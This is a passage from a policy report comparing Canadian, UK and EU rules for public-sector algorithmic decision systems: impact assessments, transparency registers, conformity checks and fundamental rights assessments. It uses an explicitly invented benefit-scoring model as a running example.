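A third problem was that the Directive set no date for publishing an AIA, so a department could release one long after the system had begun to affect people. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a letter from the government's chief information officer to departments, announced that departments must now publish both the AIA and the peer review's findings before launch. The amendments also extended bias testing from the data to the model, clarified what an explanation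 should contain, added questions about why the department wanted automation, and set the interval between reviews at two years. Existing systems had until April 2024 to meet the new rules.

The next review began in 2024 and focused on whether departments were complying. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each AIA and, before launch, send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the Directive. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview of these summaries. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and use the records to correct problems.

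The last of these proposals could matter more for the benefit model than the whole questionnaire. If caseworkers kept overriding low scores for psychiatric claimants, the agency would have evidence from live decisions that the model was treating those claimants badly. The record of overrides would be much less useful if caseworkers had no time to override anything, or if the agency had used its level II rating to remove caseworkers from the decisions.

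The same proposals included new AIA questions on disability, including whether the department had tested the system's performance "across a diverse spectrum of disability". An agency that had tested only for physical conditions would find it hard to answer yes honestly. But the question is only about whether a test took place, so an agency could answer yes even if its test had found the fourfold gap.

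One proposal would have reduced openness. The Secretariat wanted to drop the duty to release custom source code because no other government software was subject to one. It also wanted to remove the option of publishing a system's specifications in a scientific journal instead of having a peer review, because a journal's reviewers would probably not examine the ethical questions. Another proposal would have ended the exemption for the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other officers who report to Parliament.

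The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the result in general terms: more transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The AIA now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34. Its current instructions confirm that departments must review, approve and update their assessments.

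### What happens to a department that ignores it

The Secretariat maintains the AIA, advises departments on how to complete it and oversees their compliance. No outside regulator can fine a department for breaching the Directive. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, by contrast, the Spanish and Irish authorities have fined public bodies over poor assessments.

The 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to respond to breaches with any measure it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, the law on how the government manages its money. Bitar and colleagues explain that minor breaches might lead to training or discussions, while serious ones could bring financial penalties for individual officials or limits on a department's authority. At the time of their 2022 review, the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action over the Directive.

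A lack of punishment would be reassuring only if independent evidence showed that departments were complying. In 2022 the Secretariat was still working out how to get that evidence, and people it consulted asked for open data on compliance. The signed summaries proposed in 2024 would help, but departments would still be reporting on their own systems. The Secretariat also has an awkward double role because it publishes AIAs for its own projects, including one in the Open Government Portal for a staffing pilot with a tool called Knockri.

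A person who loses a benefit can appeal the decision through the normal process, and the department must tell her how. An appeal could correct her own case, but it would not make the department complete a missing AIA, and she might not know that an AIA should exist.

### How many systems have an assessment

Three years after the Directive took effect, departments had published only five AIAs. Bitar and colleagues suggested that the number was low because older systems were exempt, the pandemic had diverted staff, and departments had been fairly slow to automate decisions. They also thought that many institutions might not have known about the Directive or understood which systems it covered. Unlike the other explanations, this one would mean that compliance was poor.

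Departments have since published more assessments. In December 2022 the immigration department published one for tools that help process applications from privately sponsored refugees, and Veterans Affairs Canada released one for its Mental Health Benefit. The Open Government Portal lists the Veterans Affairs assessment and another for the recognition of vaccination certificates in ArriveCAN, the government's travel app. The Secretariat's team regards the process as a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

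Outsiders were finding many more systems. In April 2024 Joanna Redden, a professor at Western University in Ontario, released a database of 303 automated tools, compiled from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. CTV News reported in *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* that federal agencies used 95% of them. The government had had a rule about publishing assessments for five years, but a researcher had to compile the list of tools it was using.

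In November 2025, the Government of Canada published its own register of more than 400 AI systems at 42 institutions, from early experiments to tools in daily use (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Officials assembled it from existing records, including the published Algorithmic Impact Assessments, and called it a "minimum viable product". They planned to consult the public in 2026 and then replace it with an improved version.

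*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register and found that 39% of the systems (about 160) were in production and 44% were still in development. The gap between the 409 systems and the five AIAs does not show that almost nobody complies, because the AIAs date from 2022 and the register from 2025, and a large share of the registered systems do not need an assessment.

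Some systems in the register, such as a tool for detecting oil spills, do not make or support decisions about anyone. Others, such as a Canada Revenue Agency system that looks for fraudulent transactions, belong to bodies exempt from the Directive. Systems in development do not need a published AIA until they are about to go live.

Das and colleagues found that 21.4% of the systems, or about 88, use personal information. If those are as likely as the rest to be in production, a very rough estimate is that 34 of them are already running. The number of systems that need an AIA could be higher, because decisions about businesses also count and almost a quarter of the entries do not specify their data. It could also be lower, because some of the 34 may be old, exempt or unrelated to any decision. A few dozen is still a more sensible figure than 409 to compare with the number of published AIAs.

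The study also found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but internal systems can still affect the public. The benefit model would presumably count as internal because its users are caseworkers. The real entries include a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who assess employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers. The scope guide lists summaries for officers deciding on eligibility as a use that the Directive covers, so this tool would probably need an AIA if it is recent enough and in use.

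The register fields that Das and colleagues describe include each system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and status, but not whether the Directive applies to it or where to find its AIA. Adding those two fields would let anyone count the missing assessments, and would take departments very little work.

The register also falls short of the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, which said the register would cover how each model was trained, how the department checks its quality, and what it does about bias. Das and colleagues found that many entries mention no risks or limitations, and that few explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise a mistake. They conclude that the register makes systems visible without helping people to contest them. They studied only the descriptions, not the systems, so a department with a poor entry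 may still have careful staff and good tests.

The published AIAs should fill some of these gaps, since they contain a department's answers on data, bias and appeals. But departments assess themselves, so the AIAs' usefulness depends on whether the answers are true. For systems at level II and above, a peer reviewer should have checked them. No outside check is required at level I, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to be rated level I avoids the review that might have caught the error.

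## The UK's public records of government algorithms, from 2021

A claimant in Britain who wonders whether an algorithm scored her application can check a public register on GOV.UK, the government's website. Public bodies describe their tools there using a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the ATRS doesn't score tools or trigger further duties.

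### From a voluntary template to a requirement

Before the launch in November 2021, officials ran three weeks of focus groups and online discussions with members of the public. According to Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), a civil service blog post, the study recommended two tiers of information. Tier 1 is a few sentences for general readers on what a tool does and why. Tier 2 has the detail that a journalist, academic or campaigner might want.

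Publishing these records was voluntary, and few public bodies did it. After pilots in early 2022, the government released six records from central departments, police forces and regulators, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Computer Weekly reported that there were seven by March 2024. In a survey by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, only eight of 32 organisations said they always or usually complied with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS).

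On 6 February 2024 the government announced that central government would have to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* (2024), a joint letter from campaigners, academics, lawyers and unions, welcomed the announcement and asked ministers to write the duty into a data protection bill then before Parliament. That bill fell at the 2024 general election, and the duty never became law.

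The first phase covered the 16 largest ministerial departments and the tax authority, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament. The UK government published the detailed rules in December 2024, ten months after the announcement, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

### Which tools need a record, and when

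The policy applies to all government departments and to arm's-length bodies that serve the public or regularly deal with it. Arm's-length bodies, such as HM Land Registry, operate with some independence from their parent departments. Councils and police forces may publish records but do not have to, so South Wales Police would not have to publish one for the cameras in the Bridges case.

A tool needs a record if it significantly influences a decision that affects the public or deals with the public directly, as a chatbot does. Scoring or sorting cases within a longer process can count as significant influence. One of the policy's examples of a tool that needs a record is a machine-learning score that helps a department determine people's eligibility for benefits.

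The same software can be in or out of scope depending on its use. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record if it digitises an archive, but it may need one if it reads application forms, because misreading some people's handwriting could affect whether their applications succeed. Forecasts of overall demand for a service are out of scope because they are not decisions about individuals.

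The duty to publish a record begins when a tool reaches its beta, pilot or production phase, though teams can publish earlier. The policy sets no deadline and, unlike Canada's rules, does not require a record before the tool handles its first real case. The agency could score several months of disability claims in a pilot while still drafting the record. The ATRS is therefore not strictly a pre-launch disclosure duty, although a department could treat it as one by publishing before launch.

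A department decides what to leave out by imagining a freedom of information request for the complete record. It may omit, or describe in vaguer terms, whatever it could lawfully refuse to release. If it could refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing, though the policy says this is likely to be rare. The policy also warns against claiming commercial secrecy too broadly, on the grounds that companies selling tools for use on the public should accept this level of openness.

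The welfare agency is most likely to be tempted by the exemption for "gaming". It might argue that claimants would tailor their applications if they knew which medical details raised the score. That concern is reasonable for the model's exact weights, but it is a weak reason not to disclose what kinds of evidence the model uses.

### A record for the benefit model

According to the UK government's guidance for public bodies, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a record usually takes three to five hours to write once a team has the information. Here are the main things a record covers, with invented answers for the welfare agency.

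| Field | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| Name | Disability Claim Scoring Model |
| Short description | Gives each application a score from 0 to 100 to help caseworkers decide |
| Owner | Disability claims team; the director of disability benefits is accountable |
| Supplier | The company that built the model under contract |
| Phase | Production |
| Role in the decision | A caseworker sees the score, reads the evidence and decides |
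| Appeals | Claimants can appeal in the normal way |
| Data | Past disability decisions and the evidence behind them |
| Performance | Wrongly marks down 6.5% of applicants who qualify |
| Risks and assessments | Inaccurate scores; staff training in place; DPIA completed |

The claimant whose refusal letter mentions only a score of 34 would learn from the record what the score was for, who was accountable for it and which company had built the model. Her lawyer would know whom to write to and could ask for the DPIA by name.

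Every answer in the table is true, but she could not learn from the average error rate of 6.5% that the model makes errors on psychiatric applicants four times as often as on others. The record contains nothing about her own case, and she could not tell from it whether caseworkers read the files or simply follow the score, because "a caseworker decides" would be true either way.

A reader would also have to take the agency's word for everything in the record. The central ATRS team makes useful comments on drafts and uploads the finished record, but it does not carry out an independent audit. Canada at least requires a peer reviewer to check the answers for systems at level II and above.

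### The welfare department's fairness analysis

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, had measured gaps of this kind in one of its own models. The model helps pick out possible fraud among people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. In a February 2024 analysis, the department found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

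The public found out that December, when The Guardian reported on documents the Public Law Project obtained through a freedom of information request. Over the summer the department had given an assurance that the system raised no immediate concerns of discrimination. It defended the model by saying that a human makes the final decision, and considered its continued use reasonable and proportionate. It had not yet tested for differences by race, sex or religion.

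The finding is easy to overstate, because even a small difference can be statistically significant across thousands of claims. The department also withheld details that would have shown which groups fared worse. A fraud check doesn't by itself mean a claim is refused, but even a short delay may harm someone who needs an advance to buy food.

Still, the DWP had measured the gap, which the invented agency has a reason to avoid doing, but it had no duty to tell anyone. In an ATRS record, the department could truthfully have stated that it had carried out a fairness analysis without giving the result. If departments had been required to publish error rates by group, with exceptions for real fraud risks, the public would have learned more than it could from general descriptions.

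### Records published and tools in use

The register has grown from almost nothing since the government made it compulsory.

| Date | Published records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 6 | OECD OPSI |
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | 59 | Data in Government |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
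| Early December 2026 | 161 | KBY Technologies |

The January 2025 figure comes from the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, concluded that slow progress on transparency was risking public trust. It asked the technology department to report within six months on how well other departments were complying.

The May figure is from Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Of the 59 records, 36 were from the preceding few months, with 26 from central government and ten from devolved administrations and councils.

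In its reply to the committee, HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government said it aimed to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that the government met this target.

This is real progress, but the target excluded arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department launched or noticed after March 2025. It also relied on each department's own list, so a department could meet the target even if it had overlooked a tool.

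*58% of the UK Government's New AI Tools Use Large Language Models*, a count of the whole register by the technology company KBY Technologies, found 100 records first published in 2025 and only 38 in 2026. The slowdown may mean that departments had cleared their backlog or that pressure eased after the deadline, but the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

Nobody has a reliable total of tools in use to compare with the 161 records. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that no single reporting system counts every AI tool in operation across government (Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*). The best survey is in the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, published in March 2024, which found that 37% of responding bodies had deployed AI and another 37% were piloting or planning it. Computer Weekly put the number of AI-related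 government contracts in the hundreds, but one contract can cover several tools or none that affect the public.

In 2023 the Public Law Project, a campaigning charity, opened its own register, Tracking Automated Government, to help fill the gap in official records. Compiled from freedom of information requests, official documents and press reports, it began with more than 40 tools, when the official collection had six. The two lists are not directly comparable, because the charity included tools that no one had to record. In Canada, too, a small outside team found several times more tools than the government had published.

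Canada's register is much longer, but it includes early experiments and other systems that would not need a UK record. Some UK records still have little to do with individual decisions, such as the one for the Met Office's weather forecasting supercomputer. Others are closer to the concerns behind the ATRS, such as one for a tool that helps decide which vehicle-testing garages inspectors should visit.

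The government could produce a better comparison from information it has already requested. It asked each organisation to map its in-scope tools before writing records. If it published how many tools each one found, readcould subtract the number of records to see how many tools lack one. It could also publish "nil returns", in which a body reports that it has nothing to record, so that readers could distinguish agencies with no tools from those that never replied. The Veterinary Medicines Directorate sent a nil return in August 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens*.

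### What happens to a department that publishes nothing

No regulator can fine a department for a missing record, because the duty to publish one is, as Murray told Parliament, a "policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement". A claimant could perhaps argue in court that a department had ignored its own policy, but she would first have to discover that the tool existed.

The government enforces the ATRS mainly through funding. Murray explained that a team requesting a budget for a tool within the ATRS's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This gives the team a strong reason to cooperate.

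According to HM Treasury, however, officials check only digital spending that is above certain thresholds and flagged as AI. A cheap tool that existing staff build themselves could fall below the threshold, and a team might not think of an older statistical scoring model as AI. An agency could also commit to publishing a record and then fail to do so. Once it has paid for the benefit model, refusing the next budget would be a slow way to obtain the missing record and might hurt claimants more than managers.

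Publicity may do as much as the spending rules to get records published. The Public Accounts Committee got the government to set a deadline, and most of the records appeared after that. But the committee was "seriously concerned" about whether the technology department had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector.

### Attempts to put the duties into law

In September 2024 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill in the House of Lords. It would have required public authorities to complete an impact assessment before using an algorithmic system to make or support decisions, and would have given the transparency standards a statutory basis. It was a private member's bill, proposed without the government's backing, and such bills rarely succeed. The Lords debated it that December, but it did not become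 law.

The bill would have brought the UK closer to Canada's system, with the added force of an Act of Parliament. The agency would have had to write about discrimination before launching the benefit model, instead of describing the model once it was running. Canada's experience suggests that the questions in the assessment would still have determined whether the agency measured the psychiatric error rate.

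The government had promised its own AI bill. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out its plans for new laws, it said it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful AI models. By March 2025, the charity Glitch called the bill "non-moving" in *UK Public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*. The UK still had no general AI law in September 2026, when a parliamentary committee again pressed ministers to act. A bill limited to the most powerful models would not have covered a welfare agency's scoring model anyway.

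### Existing regulators or a new law

The government set out its reasons for not passing a general AI law in a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It argued that the risk of an AI system depends on how people use it, and that the regulators who already oversee medicines, finance or personal data understand those uses best. It gave these regulators five broad principles to apply, including fairness and transparency, but did not make them legally binding. It also argued that a rigid law could hold back useful products and soon go out of date.

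The Labour government elected in 2024 mostly kept the existing approach but changed the emphasis. In his foreword to the response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote that the AI race was speeding up and that Britain "must continue to move fast". Ministers can also cite existing powers that work. The ICO used data protection law to make Snap rewrite its assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute tests some of the most capable models even though the UK has no general AI statute.

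Critics reply that the existing laws leave gaps. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and says that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, also objects that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find faults. But it credits the government with reducing some risks, especially to national security.

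*ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, published the same month by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, makes a similar case about government's own use of AI. It describes public-sector AI as opaque and unaccountable. Three MPs from different parties supported the group's call for regulation based on human rights.

The disabled claimant's options show why both sides have a point. She can appeal her refusal to a tribunal, complain to the ICO about her data, or take a discrimination claim to court, perhaps with help from the equality regulator. A new AI law might add little to these rights. But the tribunal would look at her claim, the ICO would look at the handling of her data, and the court would consider whatever evidence of discrimination she could produce. For that, she would need the error rates for psychiatric and physical claims, which no one has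 to publish.

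## The EU AI Act's checks before sale and before use, 2021 to 2024

A British agency that publishes nothing about its scoring model ignores a government policy, but under the EU's AI Act both the agency and the company that sold it the model would be breaking the law. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most regulators elsewhere had issued. The Act's main checks come before sale and before first use. The provider, which develops the system and markets it under its own name, must show before sale that the system meets a set of requirements. Some deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, must assess how it could affect people's rights before they first use it.

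The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. According to europeansources.info, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

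### Two routes to "high-risk"

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes few or no requirements on most AI systems. A provider may sell a high-risk system only after a check.

The European Commission's *Article 6* gives two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first is for the system to be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. That law must also require an outside body to check the product before sale. The listed laws include those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. Laws on cars and aircraft are in a separate part of the list, and those sectors' own laws will deal with any AI in them.

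The second route is through use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as remote facial recognition and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- education, such as admissions and exam marking
- employment, such as sorting job applications
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
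- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

The benefit model is high-risk by the second route. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page has an almost identical example, a system that works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. As in Canada, it makes no difference that a human takes the final decision.

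In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped the procedures in the product laws that the product route relies on. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, though they write in their own name. They criticise the route for depending on how legislators rated a product before anyone considered putting AI in it. If a safety law lets a manufacturer check its own machine, an AI safety component in that machine is not high-risk, even if the AI makes the machine more dangerous.

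Their most worrying example is custom-made medical devices. Most of these need no outside check, including custom software whose advice could lead to a patient's death. This also means the software is not high-risk under the AI Act, so none of the requirements for high-risk systems apply to it. Newer EU rules on machinery partly solve the problem by requiring an outside check for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, but most of the other product laws have no similar requirement.

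### When a provider can exempt its own system

In the Commission's 2021 proposal, every use on the Annex III list was high-risk. The adopted Act has an exemption in Article 6(3) for a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The provider makes this judgement itself. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

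- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews the result
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health or economic situation. Scoring a disability claim almost certainly counts as profiling, so the vendor of the benefit model could not exempt it.

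The vendor could instead remove the score and sell a tool that summarises each claimant's medical reports. According to the European Commission, such a tool is exempt if it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This is sensible when caseworkers have time to open the reports. But the exemption depends on how the provider intends people to use the tool, and a caseworker with forty files a day may read only the summary. A summary that leaves out a psychiatrist's letter could do as much damage as a low score.

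A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before sale, register the system and show the reasons to any authority that asks. It does not need approval. If an authority suspects that the provider misclassified the system, it can evaluate the system and require the provider to comply. The provider can also be fined if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules (Article 80, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*).

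The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, but the Commission missed that date. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, and the consultation on them ran until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

### What the provider must build and document

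Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. The table summarises them, based on AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full Act, and adds what the vendor of the benefit model might do.

| Article | Requirement | The benefit model's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life; test against measures chosen in advance | Lists wrongful refusal as a risk and sets a maximum error rate before testing |
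| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; look for biases that could lead to discrimination | Checks whether the agency's past decisions were unfair to psychiatric claimants |
| 11: technical documentation | Complete a detailed file before sale and keep it up to date | Records how accurate the model is for each group of claimants |
| 12: record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Logs each score and the version of the model that produced it |
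| 13: instructions | Tell deployers what the system can do, where it fails and how to interpret its output | Explains what a score of 34 means |
| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, question and override it | Warns caseworkers about automation bias and lets them reject a score |
| 15: accuracy and security | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declares the error rates in the instructions |

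The provider also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, with named people responsible for them.

These requirements come closer to covering the psychiatric error rate than anything in the GDPR, the Canadian questionnaire or the British template. The technical documentation must cover the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used, so a vendor that recorded only the overall error rate of 6.5% would have an incomplete file. The instructions must also include performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate".

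The Act still does not set a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. Article 9 lets the vendor choose its own measures and thresholds, so the vendor could choose a threshold that the model already meets. The vendor also has to decide which groups to compare, and might leave out psychiatric claimants.

Representative test data can also include too few cases from a small group to measure the model's error rate for that group precisely. Suppose the vendor tests the model on 500 closed files of people who qualified, with 450 physical cases and 50 psychiatric ones to match the proportions in real claims. If the model wrongly marks down ten of the 50 psychiatric cases, the measured error rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. To narrow that range, the vendor would have to collect extra psychiatric files. Article 10 helps a little, since it allows providers,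 under strict conditions, to process sensitive data in order to detect and correct bias.

### Who checks the system before sale

The provider must then put the system through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* specifies who carries out the assessment.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot | Usually a notified body, under the product's own safety law |
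| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, where those standards and specifications are missing or the provider does not fully apply them | A notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider alone |

The Act therefore requires no independent audit before sale for most uses on the Annex III list, including sorting job applicants, marking exams, scoring borrowers and assessing benefit claims. Providers in these areas cannot choose the notified-body procedure, although they could hire an auditor voluntarily.

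Under internal control, which Annex VI describes in less than a page, the provider assesses itself. The benefit model's vendor would verify that its quality management system meets the Act and examine its technical documentation to see whether the model satisfies Articles 9 to 15. It would then confirm that it had designed the model, and planned to monitor it, as the documents describe. Canada would require at least one outside expert to review the same model.

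Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system, reads the technical documentation and gets access to the training and test data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it can run its own. It can examine the trained model only when other ways of verifying compliance have failed. After issuing a certificate, it carries out periodic audits. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years.

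Jacobs and colleagues consider the return visits essential because a system that keeps learning can get worse after an inspection, and only repeated checks reveal whether the company follows its own procedures. Internal control has no equivalent to these visits. The researchers found a similar problem with products, because some of the older safety laws require a check of the product but not of how the company manages quality. A 2026 amendment, shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, has since added the quality management check.

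When police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public authority, normally the data protection regulator, takes the place of the notified body. The regulator might therefore examine a system like the one in Cardiff before an EU police force used it on a shopping street, provided the law allowed that use.

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in its documentation. The benefit model's vendor could probably describe its yearly retraining in advance and avoid a new assessment each time, much as in Canada. It would still have to monitor the model and keep its documents current.

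According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. The 2024 text made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, giving their providers and deployers until August 2030 to comply whether or not the design had changed.

### Standards, the declaration and the CE mark

The Act uses phrases such as "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate level of accuracy", which are too vague for an engineer to apply, so harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, and experts, many from industry, draft the text. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its system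 meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

The benefit model's vendor does not have to follow a standard, but without one it would have to explain and defend its own method. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which have the same legal effect as standards.

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research reports that the first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development.

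Without standards, a provider of biometric systems must go to a notified body, but once the full set exists, a provider that follows it can use internal control instead. Biometrics is the only area of Annex III with a compulsory outside check, so that area will probably have fewer such checks as the standards improve. Lawmakers apparently thought that a detailed standard could substitute for an independent assessor, which is plausible for cybersecurity but harder to accept for discrimination. A standard can specify how to measure the gap between psychiatric and physical claimants, but how large a gap a welfare system should tolerate is a political question, and engineers on a standards committee are not obviously the right people to answer it.

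After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, a short document in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance, and keeps it for ten years. The provider then adds the CE mark, in digital form if the system is only available digitally. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the mark. The mark on the benefit model would have no number, so a buyer who knew the rules could tell that only the vendor had checked it. Many buyers would probably assume from the CE mark that someone other than the vendor had checked the system.

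### Why the Act relies on self-assessment

The Commission defended this arrangement in its 2021 proposal, and the preamble to the adopted Act repeats the main argument. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but a hiring tool or a benefit model creates different risks, so the preamble describes limiting outside assessment as appropriate "at least in an initial phase". The Commission also wanted to spare manufacturers duplicate checks. Jacobs and colleagues recount that it had already planned, in a 2020 white paper, to fold the AI checks into existing product procedures.

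The concern about experience is serious. If the law had required thousands of audits from a profession that barely existed, providers might have waited years for a certificate or received one from an assessor who did not understand the system.

The EU's data protection authorities disagreed. In a joint opinion in June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for outside assessment before sale to be the general rule for high-risk AI. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, argued in its 2021 comments that the product route would miss products that AI makes more dangerous. Its members would profit from a wider inspection duty. Jacobs and colleagues, who also work in certification, made the same criticism five years later. Their example of the custom-made medical devices is convincing regardless of their interest.

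Other critics had doubts about the outside assessors, known as notified bodies. Most are private, and the provider chooses one and signs a contract with it. Scholars cited by Jacobs and colleagues object to this relationship, which resembles the one between Enron and its auditor. However, notified bodies must satisfy a national authority that they are competent and independent.

Article 43(6) of the adopted text lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas without proposing a new law. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. The effect of internal control will be hard to judge, because providers that check themselves keep the results in their own files. The Commission would have to rely on what inspectors happen to find and on the incidents that providers report.

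The case for an outside check of the benefit model seems stronger than the case against. The agency may not have the skills to test the model it is buying, and claimants cannot go to another agency. A shortage of auditors was a good reason to phase in the duty, but a weaker reason to leave out the start date.

### The agency's own assessment

The agency has a separate duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a system on the Annex III list. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such duty, and Parliament pushed for it in the negotiations. It applies to:

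- bodies governed by public law
- private organisations that provide public services, which the European Commission's *Recital 96* links to fields such as education, healthcare, social services and housing
- any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance

AI used in critical infrastructure is exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and so is AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a product. A private employer that uses a high-risk tool to sort CVs does not have to carry out a FRIA either. This omission is notable because employers' data protection assessments did poorly when the ICO examined them in Britain.

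The welfare agency is a public body, so it must write one. The table shows the six required elements with invented answers.

| Element | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Caseworkers see the score when they open a disability claim |
| How long and how often | Every working day, for three years |
| Who is likely to be affected | Disability claimants, including people with psychiatric conditions |
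| The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful refusal and loss of income; the vendor's instructions show more errors in psychiatric cases |
| How humans will oversee the system | A second caseworker reviews every low psychiatric score |
| What happens if the risks materialise | The agency suspends the score, rechecks past refusals and handles complaints |

A careful agency would give these answers. The fourth depends heavily on the vendor, because the agency must take account of the information in the vendor's instructions. If the instructions include a measured psychiatric error rate, the agency cannot reasonably ignore it. If they omit the rate, the agency could complete the answer by writing "possible inaccurate scores", because Article 27 does not require it to run its own tests.

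The list also has surprising gaps. Unlike a DPIA, it does not require the agency to consider whether it needs a model at all. Only the element on human oversight deals directly with preventing harm, and the last element covers what the agency will do after harm has occurred. Consultation is optional, though the recital suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

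If a DPIA already covers part of this, the FRIA complements it, so the agency would not have to describe the same process twice. In similar cases, the agency could also rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing assessment. This saves work, but an agency in a hurry might adopt the provider's account of the risks without considering how its own caseworkers will use the score.

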